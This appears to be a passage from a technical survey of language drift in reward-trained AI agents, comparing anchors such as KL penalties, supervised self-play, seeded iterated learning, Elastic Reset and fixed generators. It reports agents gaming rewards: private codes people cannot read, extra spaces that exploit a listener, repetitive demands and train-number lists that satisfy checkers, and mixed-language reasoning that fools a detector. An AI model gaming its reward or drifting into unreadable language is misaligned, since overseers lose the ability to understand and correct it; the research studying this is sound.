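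They call pragmatic drift the most severe kind because a speaker and listener that learn together can adapt to each other in ways that differ from human conventions. This problem also affects agents that don't use language. Pragmatic drift is also the hardest kind to detect automatically, because detecting it requires knowing how a person would interpret the sentence in this game.

Pragmatic drift caused the fewest misunderstandings, though. People still understood the most drifted pair's captions 88% of the time, compared with 81% for random ones. Fine-tuning without a penalty, which ruined the grammar, lowered people's understanding by 16 points compared with plain captioning. Pragmatic drift is severe mainly because more human text wouldn't fix it and nobody would notice it without testing on people.

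### Training against the fixed listener

Lazaridou and colleagues then retrained four speakers against the fixed listener.

| Speaker | Fixed listener, before and after | People, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reward fine-tuning, KL penalty | 77% to 81% | 69% to 75% |
| Multi-task, weak language term | 71% to 80% | 71% to 68% |
| Product of experts, λ = 0 | 81% to 93% | 81% to 86% |
| Noisy channel | 84% to 88% | 86% to 87% |

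"Before" refers to the versions trained with a joint listener. Three of the four speakers did better with people, although the changes are too small for any to be certain. The product of experts gained 12 points with the fixed listener but only 5 with people, so more than half of its improvement depended on that one network. The multi-task speaker gained 9 points with the network and none with people. This is the same overfitting that made Facebook's negotiators stubborn. The fine-tuned speaker scored 75%, no better than the captioning model, even with both a frozen listener and a KL penalty.

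In *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, Wang, White and colleagues (2021) tested how well a fixed listener alone keeps a speaker to English. Their speakers learned from scratch to describe one of three pictures of coloured shapes so that a listener could identify it. With a vocabulary of 15 suitable words, a speaker scored 90% on new games with its training listener and 80% with a listener it had not trained with. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 51,000 tokens, it scored 94% with its training listener but 36% with a new one, where guessing would score 33%. Only 1% of the tokens it produced were among those used in the descriptions of shapes.

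The cause was the listener's overconfidence. It had learned only from sensible descriptions but still picked a picture with near certainty when given nonsense, so the speaker learned which nonsense led to which picture. Wang and colleagues replaced the single listener with the average of up to 30, trained separately on different data. These listeners agreed about normal descriptions but disagreed about nonsense, so nonsense received little reward. As the group grew, the difference between results with training listeners and new ones shrank. With 30 listeners, 48% of the speaker's tokens came from the normal vocabulary. The new listeners were also networks, so the test shows that the messages worked with listeners outside training but doesn't show that people could read them.

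### What a reranker can't say

A reranker only chooses among sentences written by a frozen captioning model, so its grammar is as good as that model's. But it can only choose a suitable sentence if one is among the 20 samples. If the captioning model writes a suitable sentence 5% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 samples will be suitable. If it does so 1% of the time, the chance is 18%, and drawing 100 samples raises it only to 63%. Training on reward can't improve these odds because it doesn't change the captioning model.

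Better proposals improved both methods' results with people. When Lazaridou and colleagues replaced the 20 machine-written sentences with human captions of the target, the product of experts rose from 81% to 93% and the noisy channel reranker from 86% to 88%. People choosing their own captions had reached 97%.

Lazaridou and colleagues warn that the method will do poorly with more general language models that are only weakly tied to the situation, such as GPT-2. Their captioning model is given the target picture, so most of its sentences are at least about the right picture. A general model might produce 20 fluent sentences about something else, and none of them would help the listener.

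### Later games with human listeners

A speaker and listener that never trained together can still share a code that people can't read. *Communication breakdown* (Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2022) tested how well an existing image retriever could use captions to find one video frame among ten similar ones. It succeeded 27.9% of the time with captions from an existing captioning model and 17.4% with human captions, even though only the people had seen the other frames when writing. On a subset chosen so that the retriever would succeed half the time with machine captions, people given the same captions succeeded 12.8% of the time, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. The captioning model and retriever use the same kind of image network, which may account for some of their agreement. So when machine and human listeners perform differently, reward training isn't necessarily the cause.

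Moving away from human text does not always make a speaker harder to understand. Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, trained a captioning model by REINFORCE against a frozen retriever, without a divergence penalty. The model had first learned from web image descriptions, which are often vague on their own, such as "digital art selected for the #". After reward training, its captions resembled these descriptions much less, with BLEU falling from 7.3 to 3.9. But people choosing among ten similar pictures were right 47.6% of the time with the new captions, compared with 36.2% before training and 42.8% with the web descriptions. The reward had moved the model towards plain words for colours and objects. A very small learning rate probably helped to keep the captions readable. But in *Goal-driven text descriptions for images*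 (2021), a heavier weight on a similar reward helped people pick the right picture but made the captions seem less fluent.

Wright and Suhr (2026) repeated this kind of test in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* with a seven-billion-parameter model. The speaker describes an object in a photograph, and people hear the description and click on the object. Training with a KL penalty against a frozen listener, rewarding only success, raised human accuracy from 75.2% to 86.0%. Another version without the penalty earned more reward late in training, but its descriptions shrank to one or two tokens.

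The penalty didn't stop every exploit. One speaker was rewarded each time a word brought the listener's guess closer to the object. It put extra spaces in 53% of its descriptions, sometimes in the middle of words, which garbled the speech that people heard. Wright and Suhr suspect that the extra tokens gave the listener more chances to find the object. A separate machine listener scored 6.5 points higher with this speaker than with the untrained model, but people did slightly worse. The extra spaces never appeared when the same reward used a listener trained to predict where a person would look after each word. People understood the resulting speaker about as well as the untrained model, though its descriptions averaged 4.0 words instead of 15.4.

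A shared shorthand is fine if the person helps create it. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, extended this line of work to games where the same pictures recur. They trained a speaker on simulated games to prefer the shortest message that succeeds. Over a game with a human listener, its descriptions of photographs became 41% shorter while the listener's accuracy rose. A speaker trained for success alone used 7% more words as the game went on. The first speaker's final messages might have puzzled a newcomer, much as "Mike has a hat" did, but its listener had read the longer versions and seen the right answer after every guess, so the two had built the shorthand together.

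## Anchors that are renewed during training

A fixed anchor preserves the good English of an agent's first model, but also its faults, such as the supervised negotiators' readiness to accept bad deals. Fixed anchors are still the norm. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes the typical reference model as a frozen snapshot from before any reward training.

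The alternative is to renew the anchor during training. An agent can keep returning to human examples, imitate an improved copy of itself, or measure its divergence from a more recent version of itself. This usually leaves more room for the task score to rise. But if the anchor moves with the agent, no fixed reference limits the total drift in the agent's language.

### Going back to the human examples

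Supervised self-play mixes supervised updates with reward training, as Lewis and colleagues did with the Facebook negotiator. Lu and colleagues credit a 2019 workshop paper by Gupta, Lowe and others with formalising the method. In one common form, the agent minimises both losses at every step:

loss = task loss + α × imitation loss

where α sets the weight of the human examples. Lu and colleagues point out that the imitation term amounts to minimising KL(Q ‖ π), where Q is the distribution of the human data. This is the divergence penalty with its two sides exchanged. The anchor is a set of human examples instead of a model, so the agent doesn't inherit a first model's errors. It does inherit the limits of the data, which may be noisy, small or only loosely related to the task.

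Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, asked whether agents should study human examples before or after practising together (self-play). Some researchers at the time let agents invent a language first and hoped to translate it into a natural one later. Lowe and colleagues compared the two orders in two games. In one, a sender described an object with six properties in an artificial language that had one word for each value of each property. In the other, a receiver used an English caption to pick one photograph out of ten. They tested how well the receiver did with an expert speaker of the target language. In both games, the receiver did best when the agents used every human example before any self-play.

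A miniature version of the object game shows why. It had ten words for ten values, and the human examples covered only four of the words. Agents that practised before seeing the examples solved the game with a code of their own. Training on the examples then corrected the four words but left the others unchanged, so some values ended up with two words and the code stopped working. Agents that learned the four words first kept them, and developed sensible meanings for the other six through practice.

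Better invented languages would not have solved this. Lowe and colleagues replaced them with ideal ones that had the same structure as the target language and differed only in which word meant what and in word order. Training still needed three times as many examples to reach 95% accuracy.

Supervised training on the examples followed only by self-play also worked poorly, doing much worse in the photograph game than alternating between the two. With alternation, performance in English usually fell during each block of self-play and recovered in the next supervised block, but it rose overall. Freezing the sender during self-play helped slightly. The alternating schedules differed little, though, and Lowe and colleagues doubt that their ranking would hold in other games.

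### Imitating an improved copy

Seeded iterated learning (Lu et al., 2020) uses human text only to train the first agents. Each round then goes as follows.

1. The program copies the current sender and receiver, called the students, to create two teachers.
2. The teachers train together on the task for k₁ steps, with no anchor.
3. The teacher sender writes messages for a range of situations, choosing the likeliest word each time.
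4. The student sender imitates these messages for k₂ steps.
5. The student receiver adapts to the student sender, whose parameters stay fixed meanwhile. The two students then start the next round.

In the translation game, each round had 4,000 steps of reward training but only 200 steps of imitation. The idea of limiting imitation comes from research on how human languages survive as each generation learns from the one before. Learners who hear only part of a language have to generalise, so they pick up the regular patterns and miss many arbitrary exceptions. A neural network can memorise exceptions if it trains for long enough, so Lu and colleagues kept the imitation phase short.

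Suppose a teacher has found a better translation for a word that appears in hundreds of captions, and has also started to write "punk" for "child" in a few of them. The student starts out much more likely to write "child". In 200 steps it gets many corrections towards the better translation but few towards "punk", so it learns the better translation and mostly keeps writing "child". For the same reason, the student could also learn a codeword that the teacher used every time.

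Two observations support this account. In most rounds, a language model assigned higher probability to the student's messages than to those of the teacher the student had just imitated. And when Lu and colleagues stopped the rounds partway and continued with ordinary reward training, the English score fell sharply while the German score kept rising.

In a simpler game, long imitation did no harm, even though it should let the odd usage through. It became harmful only when the student learned all of the teacher's word probabilities instead of its most likely messages. Training the student on only the most likely messages may therefore do some of the filtering that Lu and colleagues attribute to short imitation.

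### Results in two games

The simpler game was a version of the Lewis game, named after the philosopher David Lewis. A sender sees an object with five properties, each with five possible values, and a receiver must reconstruct it from the sender's five words. The agents first learned the correct language from just 10 of the 3,125 possible objects, because a few more examples would have let them solve the game completely and left no drift to study. They then practised on 30 others and were tested on the rest.

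Before practice, the sender chose the correct word about 65% of the time (the language score), and the receiver recovered about 65% of the properties (the task score). Unanchored training and supervised self-play raised both scores, but the task score ended above the language score, so the receiver was recovering some properties from wrong words. Seeded iterated learning scored clearly higher on both. The teachers had to train long enough that imitation did not keep interrupting their progress, but not so long that they drifted before being imitated.

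The table gives results from the translation game. The last column shows how often an image-retrieval network, given the English message, found the right photograph among 20.

| Training | German BLEU | English BLEU | Right photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 15.68 | 29.39 | 21.9% |
| Sender frozen | 22.02 | 29.39 | 21.9% |
| No anchor | 27.11 | 14.50 | 9.7% |
| No anchor, message length capped | 26.94 | 23.41 | 18.9% |
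| Supervised self-play, α = 0.1 | 27.43 | 19.16 | 13.6% |
| Supervised self-play, α = 1 | 27.35 | 29.73 | 23.7% |
| Supervised self-play, α = 5 | 24.64 | 30.84 | 23.5% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.29 | 29.40 | 21.7% |

Each row shows the point where the German score peaked. By these figures, unanchored training lowered the English score by 14.9 points, more than the 10.2 Lu and colleagues report in their text.

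Lu and colleagues conclude that supervised self-play has to sacrifice quality in either German or English, while their own method, seeded iterated learning, does well in both. This is true at the extreme values of α, but at α = 1 supervised self-play was only 0.9 points behind in German, and its messages identified the photograph slightly more often. Seeded iterated learning made the English more probable under a language model without making it a better description of the picture.

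They also tried starting every student from the original supervised model instead of the latest student. The task score soon stopped rising, which is fairly direct evidence for the complaint against fixed anchors, although they give no figures. A KL penalty did worse than no anchor on both languages, and they blame its entropy term for encouraging odd messages. But their reference was a general model of captions that wasn't given the French sentence, so this result is weak evidence about a penalty for moving away from the supervised sender.

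Finally, 22 people compared pairs of English translations. They preferred each anchored method to the original model about 60% of the time when they could see the French sentence. When they saw only the English, they preferred the original model to seeded iterated learning by 59% to 41%, and to supervised self-play by 69% to 31%. Lu and colleagues consider the ranking of these three inconclusive, but the unanchored sender clearly lost to all of them.

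Every method failed on rare words. For a man in a harness climbing a rock wall, seeded iterated learning produced "a man that the datawall of the datad", and supervised self-play described him as "a kind of a kind of a kind".

### How each method fails, and a combination

In their second paper, Lu and colleagues compared the directions in which supervised self-play's two losses pushed the sender's parameters. The directions were unrelated at first but began to oppose each other late in training, at about the time the English collapsed. A likely source of the conflict is the difference in word frequencies between the human examples, which came from talks, and the photo captions used in the game. Raising α delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, and it lowered the German score. Lu and colleagues say they don't know how conflicting updates would cause drift, and the timing alone doesn't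 prove that they did.

Seeded iterated learning has a different weakness. Its sender is never trained on human text again after the start, and it became worse at predicting human translations of the captions. A sender can write fluent sentences and still assign low probability to the sentences a person would have written.

Supervised seeded iterated learning combines seeded iterated learning with supervised self-play. The teacher trains on both the task and human examples, while the student only imitates the teacher, so the student never trains on two conflicting losses. In the translation game, it avoided the collapse, matched the German scores of the other two methods and ended with the highest English score. It also predicted human translations better than seeded iterated learning did, though not as well as supervised self-play. Mixing human examples into the teacher's messages worked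 less well and was very sensitive to the proportions.

### A dispute over the baselines

*Countering Language Drift with KL Regularization* (Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues, 2022) reran the translation game and found that unanchored agents barely drifted. The table shows changes in BLEU from the start of the game. The rows labelled "earlier" come from the papers by Lee and colleagues and Lu and colleagues, and the other rows come from the 2022 experiments.

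| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| No anchor, earlier result (Lee) | −14.8 | +8.2 |
| No anchor, earlier result (Lu) | −14.9 | +11.4 |
| No anchor | −2.6 | +12.3 |
| Sender frozen | 0.0 | +7.1 |
| Reward for probable English | −1.1 | +12.2 |
| Supervised self-play | +0.3 | +10.5 |
| Seeded iterated learning | −4.9 | +6.3 |
| Penalty for leaving a moving average | 0.0 | +11.8 |

Noukhovitch and colleagues think the main reason is that the experiments stopped at different points. In earlier work, training continued after the German score levelled off, so the extra updates damaged the English without improving the task. Noukhovitch and colleagues judged each method by the sum of its German and English scores, and tuned the learning rates so that this sum peaked near the end of training. They also started from better models, used a simpler form of REINFORCE and scored BLEU differently,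 so the rows are not strictly comparable.

The result suggests that stopping training earlier could have avoided some of the drift in this game. It doesn't show that unanchored agents can safely be trained for longer.

The failure of seeded iterated learning is harder to explain. Noukhovitch and colleagues worked with the method's inventors for many months but could not reproduce its central effect, in which a student sender outperforms the teacher it imitates. The method's results may therefore depend on details of the original set-up that nobody has identified.

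Their own anchor was a penalty for diverging from a moving average of the sender's recent parameters. After each step, the program updates the average θ̄ from the current parameters θ by

θ̄ ← (1 − η) × θ + η × θ̄

with η slightly below 1. The average follows the sender at a delay, so the penalty resists sudden changes more than slow ones. Noukhovitch and colleagues regard drift as mostly a matter of noisy training, which a penalty of this kind smooths out. If they are right, the anchor doesn't need to know anything about English beyond what the sender already knows. A steady pull towards a private code would be another matter, because the average would follow the sender there.

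They also argued that researchers had been measuring drift only in the sender, even though many useful agents mainly receive language. A flight-booking program, for example, has to understand what a customer types, and its own wording matters less. They proposed measuring receiver drift, a loss of the receiver's ability to understand ordinary English, by giving the receiver captions written by people and scoring its German translations. To their surprise, receivers generally didn't drift. After unanchored training, the receiver understood human captions better than one that had trained with a frozen sender. It had apparently learned the sender's odd English as well as ordinary English.

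### Elastic Reset

The same group then tried moving the agent itself back at intervals. *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that keeps a moving average of the agent's parameters while the agent trains on reward. At each reset, the average replaces the agent, and then the original supervised model replaces the average. Resetting the agent directly to the original model would discard much of what it had learned, while resetting it only to the average would let the agent and the average drift away from the original together.

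Many comparisons report each method's reward and drift only at the end of training, which can mislead when one method has higher reward and another has lower drift. Noukhovitch and colleagues instead plotted the least drift that each method achieved at every level of reward. A method that drifts less than the others at every level is better whatever reward a developer wants.

In the translation game, Elastic Reset had the best tradeoff between German and English at every German score it reached. Training ran for 50,000 steps, with resets every 23,000. At the first reset, German dipped slightly and English jumped back up. German recovered within 5,000 steps, but English did not fall back to its earlier level. The final scores were 32.9 in German and 36.3 in English, which matched the English score of a frozen sender. The KL penalty reached 33.2 in German but only 30.8 in English, and supervised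 self-play reached 32.2 and 35.2. The penalty measured divergence from a general model of English, so it was again a weaker anchor than the supervised sender would have been.

A second test used the original model as the reference. GPT-2 had to complete film reviews as positively as possible, and drift was measured as the rise in its perplexity on real reviews. The standard method, with a KL penalty of strength 0.1, raised the sentiment score from 0.489 to 0.596 and perplexity from 32.45 to 33.45. Elastic Reset, with a penalty a hundred times weaker, reached a sentiment score of 0.611 and a perplexity of 33.32. The final numbers are close, but Elastic Reset reached them faster and had less drift at every level of reward. With no penalty, Elastic Reset did about as well as the standard method at its best setting.

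The curves also show the effect of each replacement on its own. Going back only to the average worked better at low rewards, because the agent lost little of its progress, while going back to the original model worked better at high rewards, because it kept drift down. Elastic Reset did better than either. This is a little puzzling, since with η = 0.99 the original model's share of the average falls below 1% after about 460 updates. If the average updates at every step, as the paper describes, then by the time of a reset thousands of steps later it should be little more than a smoothed copy of the recent agent.

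Noukhovitch and colleagues also trained LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, to answer technical questions. The two methods' curves were similar at low reward, with the KL penalty sometimes slightly ahead, and Elastic Reset was better at high reward. The methods differed more in how much they damaged other abilities. The original model solved 11.0% of a set of programming problems on its first attempt, as did the model trained with Elastic Reset, while the model with only the KL penalty solved 7.8%. Noukhovitch and colleagues acknowledge that reward models, not people, supplied the scores in these tests, so a method could have overfitted to the reward without their noticing. They also chose the time between resets by judging when the model seemed to be overfitting.

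### Changing partners and changing tasks

Agents can use a private code only with partners that share it, so if each agent practises with many others, all of them have to learn a codeword before it becomes useful. This should slow drift. Agarwal and others used such a community of agents in 2019 for conversations about pictures. Lowe and colleagues trained 50 pairs separately and then taught a single agent from all of them. This agent understood English captions significantly better than an agent from one pair, because habits peculiar to a single pair had little weight in the group.

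Varying the task can have a similar effect. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, prove this for a very small game. A sender sees a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue", and the receiver pushes a button. Red is right for the triangle and blue for the square. Let s be the probability that the sender names the right button and r the probability that the receiver follows the words literally. Reward training changes them at the rates

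ds/dt = r − ½ and dr/dt = s − ½

Each agent adapts to the other's habits. If s + r starts below 1, both fall to zero, and the pair ends with a perfect score even though "push red" now means blue. This can happen even if the receiver starts out favouring the English meaning. With r = 0.6 and s = 0.3, for example, the sender shifts the receiver away from English faster than the receiver shifts the sender towards it.

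We can add a second game with the correct buttons swapped and a second sender that starts out like the first. Both senders talk to the same receiver. The habits that mislead the receiver in one game guide it correctly in the other, so at first their effects cancel. Because the receiver slightly favours the English meanings, each sender then adapts towards them, and from then on both reinforce those meanings. Jacob and colleagues prove that in this case a receiver that starts with r above ½ never drifts, whatever the senders' starting habits. The proof covers only agents with a single adjustable number each.

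Jacob and colleagues then tested the idea in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which a sender gives orders and a receiver moves the units. Human players had supplied 76,045 orders, along with the actions that followed. The sender could choose only from the 500 most common human orders, so its English was always fluent and only the meanings could drift. They trained one receiver on the original rules and another on three sets of rules, with a separate sender for each set.

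The receivers did drift here. In the original game, spearmen are slightly stronger than swordsmen, so a receiver that misreads "swordman" as "spearman" wins more often, and this was one of the meanings that shifted most. The probabilities of building the wrong unit, summed over all unit types, come to 2.98 for the receiver trained on one set of rules and 1.98 for the other. The translation receivers may have avoided this drift because they learned from correct German captions, whereas these receivers learned only from winning and losing.

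Jacob and colleagues also paired each receiver with a sender trained only to imitate people. With this sender, the receiver trained on a single game won 48.4% of its games and the multitask receiver won 60.7%. Part of the difference came from practice, because the multitask receiver had played three times as many games, split equally among three sets of rules. When the single-game receiver was given the same total practice, it won 59.2% with the imitating sender and 86.9% with its own, compared with 76.5% for the multitask pair. For the same amount of practice, training on varied tasks therefore led to considerably worse performance with the receiver's own sender in the original game. The multitask receiver's advantage with unfamiliar senders was larger under other rules, at about two to four percentage points, but still modest.

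### Moving the reference model

Reasoning models are language models trained to work through problems step by step, usually with rewards for correct answers. They can keep improving for a long time, but a fixed reference increasingly holds them back. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how training with a fixed reference stalls after a few hundred steps, because the accumulated divergence comes to dominate the objective. ProRL, Liu and colleagues' 2025 method, periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model, so the penalty starts again from zero.

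NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) applied the same procedure to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, in a series of runs on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The penalty strength was only 0.0001. When scores on a validation set fell or stopped improving, the researchers reset the reference to a recent copy of the model and cleared the optimiser's memory of past updates. Scores were falling at the end of the first run, and they rose again after a reset with otherwise unchanged settings. Over the whole series, accuracy improved by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics and 13.9 in programming. Later resets coincided with new data, longer contexts or changes to the reward, so it is hard to tell how much each of these contributed.

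Nobody in that project measured how readable the reasoning was. Despite the reference, one run ended with the model repeating its answers and failing to stop. The researchers fixed this by penalising unfinished responses.

The effect of repeated resets follows from the formula for the best penalised agent. Suppose training reaches the optimum before each reset. The first stage multiplies the reference probability of a message by exp(R/β), the second stage multiplies the result by the same factor, and after k stages

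π_k(m | s) = π₀(m | s) × exp( k × R(m) / β ) / Z

This is the optimum for a single stage with penalty strength β/k. In the earlier example of the offer, the demand and the codeword, an agent with β = 1 uses the codeword 3.1% of the time after the first stage, 45.7% after the second and 99.7% after the fourth. By then the agent is 6.9 nats from the original model, but the penalty is small because it measures only the distance from the latest reference, which is about 0.04 nats.

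In practice, resets do more than weaken the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared them with keeping the reference fixed and lowering the penalty strength to β/2, β/3 and so on. At each stage, both methods have the same optimum. The falling penalty worked better than a constant one, but not as well as resets. The proposed explanation is that a recent reference keeps the model near good outputs found in the previous stage. Leaving more steps between resets also gave more reward for the same divergence.

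Other work supports moving the reference, at least for performance. In *ARMOR* (2026), resetting it every 80, 120 or 160 steps led to higher peak performance than never resetting it. Training improved a model whose performance had already declined, but a model that started from its best checkpoint ended markedly higher. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses a moving average of the model as the reference, so the reference updates continuously instead of at occasional resets.

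A moving reference can help train a model to change language. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) trained models to reason in a new language by gradually raising the share of their reasoning that had to be in that language. Late in training, the method resets the reference and applies a KL penalty, and performance fell substantially without these two measures. The penalty kept each step small while the model moved from one language to another. It would presumably do the same for a model moving towards a private code, if the reward favoured one.

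The reward must then define what counts as readable, and automatic checks can fail badly at this. The same paper describes another model, M-Thinker, that correctly answered a mathematics question in Thai. Its reasoning was a jumble of English and Chinese, but a language detector classified the text as Thai with more than 99.9999% confidence.

Some researchers still prefer a fixed anchor. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) trains cooperating language models in several rounds but always measures divergence from the initial model. The penalty for divergence applies only to tokens that the reward neither encourages nor discourages, so it doesn't interfere with learning the task. Training also includes imitating the initial model's answers to general questions, with one such example for every four from the task. A codeword that earned reward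 would escape the penalty, and only this imitation would discourage it.

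## Fixing the wording and training only the strategy

Most anchors let reward change an agent's wording and then pull it back towards human usage. Another design uses reward to train only a chooser, which decides what to say, such as which items to ask for. A generator, trained on human text and kept fixed while the chooser learns, turns each decision into a sentence.

Negotiators built this way reached high rewards without the endless repetition that word-by-word training often produced. They still overfitted to their practice partners. It is also less clear than it first seems how much of the benefit comes from fixing the generator.

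### Choosing first and wording second

In situation s, the chooser picks an action z, and the generator then writes a message m with probability p(m | z, s). Overall, the agent sends m with probability

π(m | s) = Σ π(z | s) × p(m | z, s)

where the sum runs over all actions. Reward changes only the first factor, through REINFORCE, and the generator's parameters stay where they were.

Suppose that for the action "ask for the hat", the generator writes "I need the hat" six times in ten and "Can I have the hat?" four times in ten. Reward can make the agent ask for the hat more often, but the two wordings stay in the same six-to-four ratio. If the generator writes "ball ball ball" at most once in a million messages whatever the action, no reward can make the agent send it more often than that, because π(m | s) is an average of the generator's probabilities across actions. A divergence penalty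 only discourages the string, and a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty.

The chooser also makes fewer decisions, one per message instead of one per word. A player in the item-splitting game typically writes three or four messages, totaling about 25 words. During training, it is easier to work out which of four decisions earned the points than which of 25.

*Modelling Hierarchical Structure between Dialogue Policy and Natural Language Generator* (2020) describes the arrangement as two policies, or rules for acting. The high-level policy picks the action, and the low-level policy picks the words. The main design question is what should count as an action. Researchers can define the actions by hand or have a network learn them from human dialogues.

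### Fifty codes for a message

Yarats and Lewis (2017), in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, had a network learn 50 codes for each combination of items in the Facebook negotiation game. The codes group messages by their effect on the conversation, because changing a single word, such as "one" to "two", can lead to very different consequences, while messages with few words in common can propose the same deal. Training has four stages.

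1. For each human message, a network tries all 50 codes and keeps the one that best predicts the next message and the likely deal. Predicting the words of the message itself doesn't count.
2. The generator learns to write the message from its code and the conversation so far. It doesn't receive the agent's item values, so the agent's goals can affect the wording only through the codes and the earlier messages.
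3. The chooser learns to predict the code from the items, their values and the conversation.
4. Reward training changes the chooser and nothing else.

Even before reward training, the agent with codes scored 6.75 against a word-by-word supervised model, while a copy of that model scored 5.33 against it. The advantage nearly disappeared against people. Yarats and Lewis ran 1,415 conversations on Mechanical Turk, in which people rated their partner's language from 1 to 5.

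| Agent | Score against people | Language rating |
|---|---|---|
| Word by word, supervised | 5.30 | 3.56 |
| Word by word, reward training | 6.01 | 3.52 |
| Word by word, rollouts | 6.99 | 3.43 |
| Codes, supervised | 5.42 | 3.68 |
| Codes, reward training | 6.26 | 3.60 |
| Codes, rollouts | 7.45 | 3.55 |
| Another person | 6.64 | 3.85 |

The agents with codes had higher scores and ratings in every pairing. But reward training lowered the language rating by 0.08 with codes and by 0.04 without them, so these ratings don't show that the fixed generator protected the language. The agent with codes was already rated higher before reward training. The word-by-word agent's rating may have fallen so little because it followed the original Facebook method, which mixes in supervised updates. Yarats and Lewis don't report how many games with people ended in a deal, so it's hard to tell how stubborn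 the agents were.

Their tests in which programs talked to each other favour the design more clearly. The agent reached higher scores with little rise in perplexity on human dialogues when reward changed only the chooser, whereas high scores came with much higher perplexity when reward changed the whole network. The agent whose whole network learned from reward, with supervised updates mixed in, also repeated a message in 12% of its dialogues, compared with 1% when only the chooser learned.

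One earlier fault persisted, but only in agents that used rollouts to plan ahead. Some of them still wrote "deal" and then proposed something new. Rollouts don't change the generator, so an agent can misuse an ordinary phrase even when its language hasn't been altered.

### Dialogue acts and borrowed sentences

*Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* represents each action as a readable dialogue act, which consists of an intent and its details, such as propose(price=150). Hand-written rules turn the partner's message into an act. The chooser then picks the intent of the reply from fewer than ten options, based only on the earlier acts and the scenario. The generator finds a sentence that a person used for the same intent in a similar context and fills in the new price. Only the chooser learns from reward, by negotiating against a fixed supervised partner.

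The researchers tested the system on the item-splitting game and on haggling over real listings from the classified ads site Craigslist, for which they collected 6,682 human dialogues. Mechanical Turk workers then chatted with each agent and rated from 1 to 5 whether it had shown reasonable human behaviour. The agents in the last two rows learned from a reward for their own gain.

| Agent | Haggling: human-likeness | Haggling: deals | Items: human-likeness | Items: own score | Items: deals |
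|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.3 | 91% | 4.6 | 5.5 | 78% |
| Words, supervised | 3.0 | 75% | 3.8 | 4.7 | 70% |
| Acts, supervised | 3.3 | 84% | 3.2 | 5.2 | 67% |
| Acts, with hand-written rules | 3.6 | 75% | 4.2 | 5.2 | 72% |
| Words, reward training | 1.7 | 31% | 1.7 | 2.9 | 33% |
| Acts, reward training | 2.8 | 22% | 2.8 | 3.3 | 38% |

Reward training hurt human-likeness much less when it could change only the acts. The models trained word by word became so repetitive that their three most frequent sentences made up between 82% and 100% of everything they wrote, depending on the reward. But the researchers left out the supervised updates that Lewis and colleagues had used, so the comparison is with a weaker form of word-by-word training. The human-likeness rating also reflects both wording and behaviour, since a partner that never moves on price may seem unreasonable however well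 it writes.

The paper concludes that the act-based agents optimised different goals while staying human-like, but its figures for conversations with people only partly support this. The researchers tried three rewards (own gain, equal outcomes and long conversations) in both games. The act-based agent did better than its supervised version on the rewarded measure in only two of these six cases. Training for equal outcomes widened the average gap between the two sides from 0.12 to 0.56 in haggling and from 0.2 to 1.2 points in item-splitting. Training for long conversations shortened haggling from 14.0 turns to 11.8.

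The agent's own gain in haggling, one of the two successes, rose from 0.06 to 1.00, which means that the agent got its full target price. That average must leave out the 78% of conversations that ended without a deal. So fixing the wording did not stop the chooser from learning what worked on one compliant partner.

The most human-like machine in both games was not trained on rewards. A learned model picked its intents, and hand-written rules set the terms, for example by splitting the difference between two prices. Developers can add such rules because the acts are readable, but adding them is harder when a network has invented its own codes.

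### Codes with trillions of combinations

In *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019) wanted learned codes that could express more than a short list of acts. Their code for a message has ten symbols, each with 20 possible values, which gives about ten trillion combinations. Again, training on reward updates the chooser but not the generator.

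They tested it on the item-splitting game and on MultiWOZ, a collection of 10,438 conversations in which an agent answers requests about trains and other services. On MultiWOZ, the agent writes each reply in a recorded dialogue instead of holding a conversation, and a program checks whether the replies contain the requested information.

| Agent | Items: score | Items: perplexity | Items: different messages | Service: success | Service: perplexity | Service: BLEU |
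|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, supervised | 3.75 | 5.23 | 109 | 61.0% | 3.98 | 18.9 |
| Words, reward training | 7.61 | 8.23 | 5 | 79.1% | 17.11 | 1.4 |
| Codes, supervised | 2.65 | 5.35 | 58 | 57.4% | 4.05 | 19.1 |
| Codes, reward training | 7.27 | 6.14 | 202 | 79.2% | 5.22 | 12.8 |

The two kinds of training produced similar task scores but very different language. The word-by-word negotiator used only five different messages in all its test games, even though it had one supervised update for every four reward updates. It had learned that the simulated partner gave in to repeated demands for the hat and ball. The agent with codes used 202 different messages, asked about preferences and varied its offers.

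In the service task, the word-by-word agent learned to list train numbers and days over and over, which satisfied the checking program. Adding one supervised update per hundred reward updates improved its language but limited its success rate.

BLEU still fell by a third with codes, from 19.1 to 12.8. The generator hadn't changed, so the fall must have come from the choice of codes. The agent may have given different information from the human operator, which would be harmless, or it may have chosen combinations of codes that the generator turns into poor English. Zhao and colleagues print a fluent reply that gives the train's times and offers a booking, but they didn't have people rate the language.

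The second possibility is real, because a fixed generator is reliable only for codes like those it was trained on. The roughly 38,000 messages in the negotiation data can cover only a tiny fraction of ten trillion combinations. Zhao and colleagues saw the problem when they trained the generator on codes inferred using the correct reply. At test time the codes had to be inferred from the conversation alone, and perplexity was 80 instead of about 5. Training the generator on codes drawn from the chooser fixed this.

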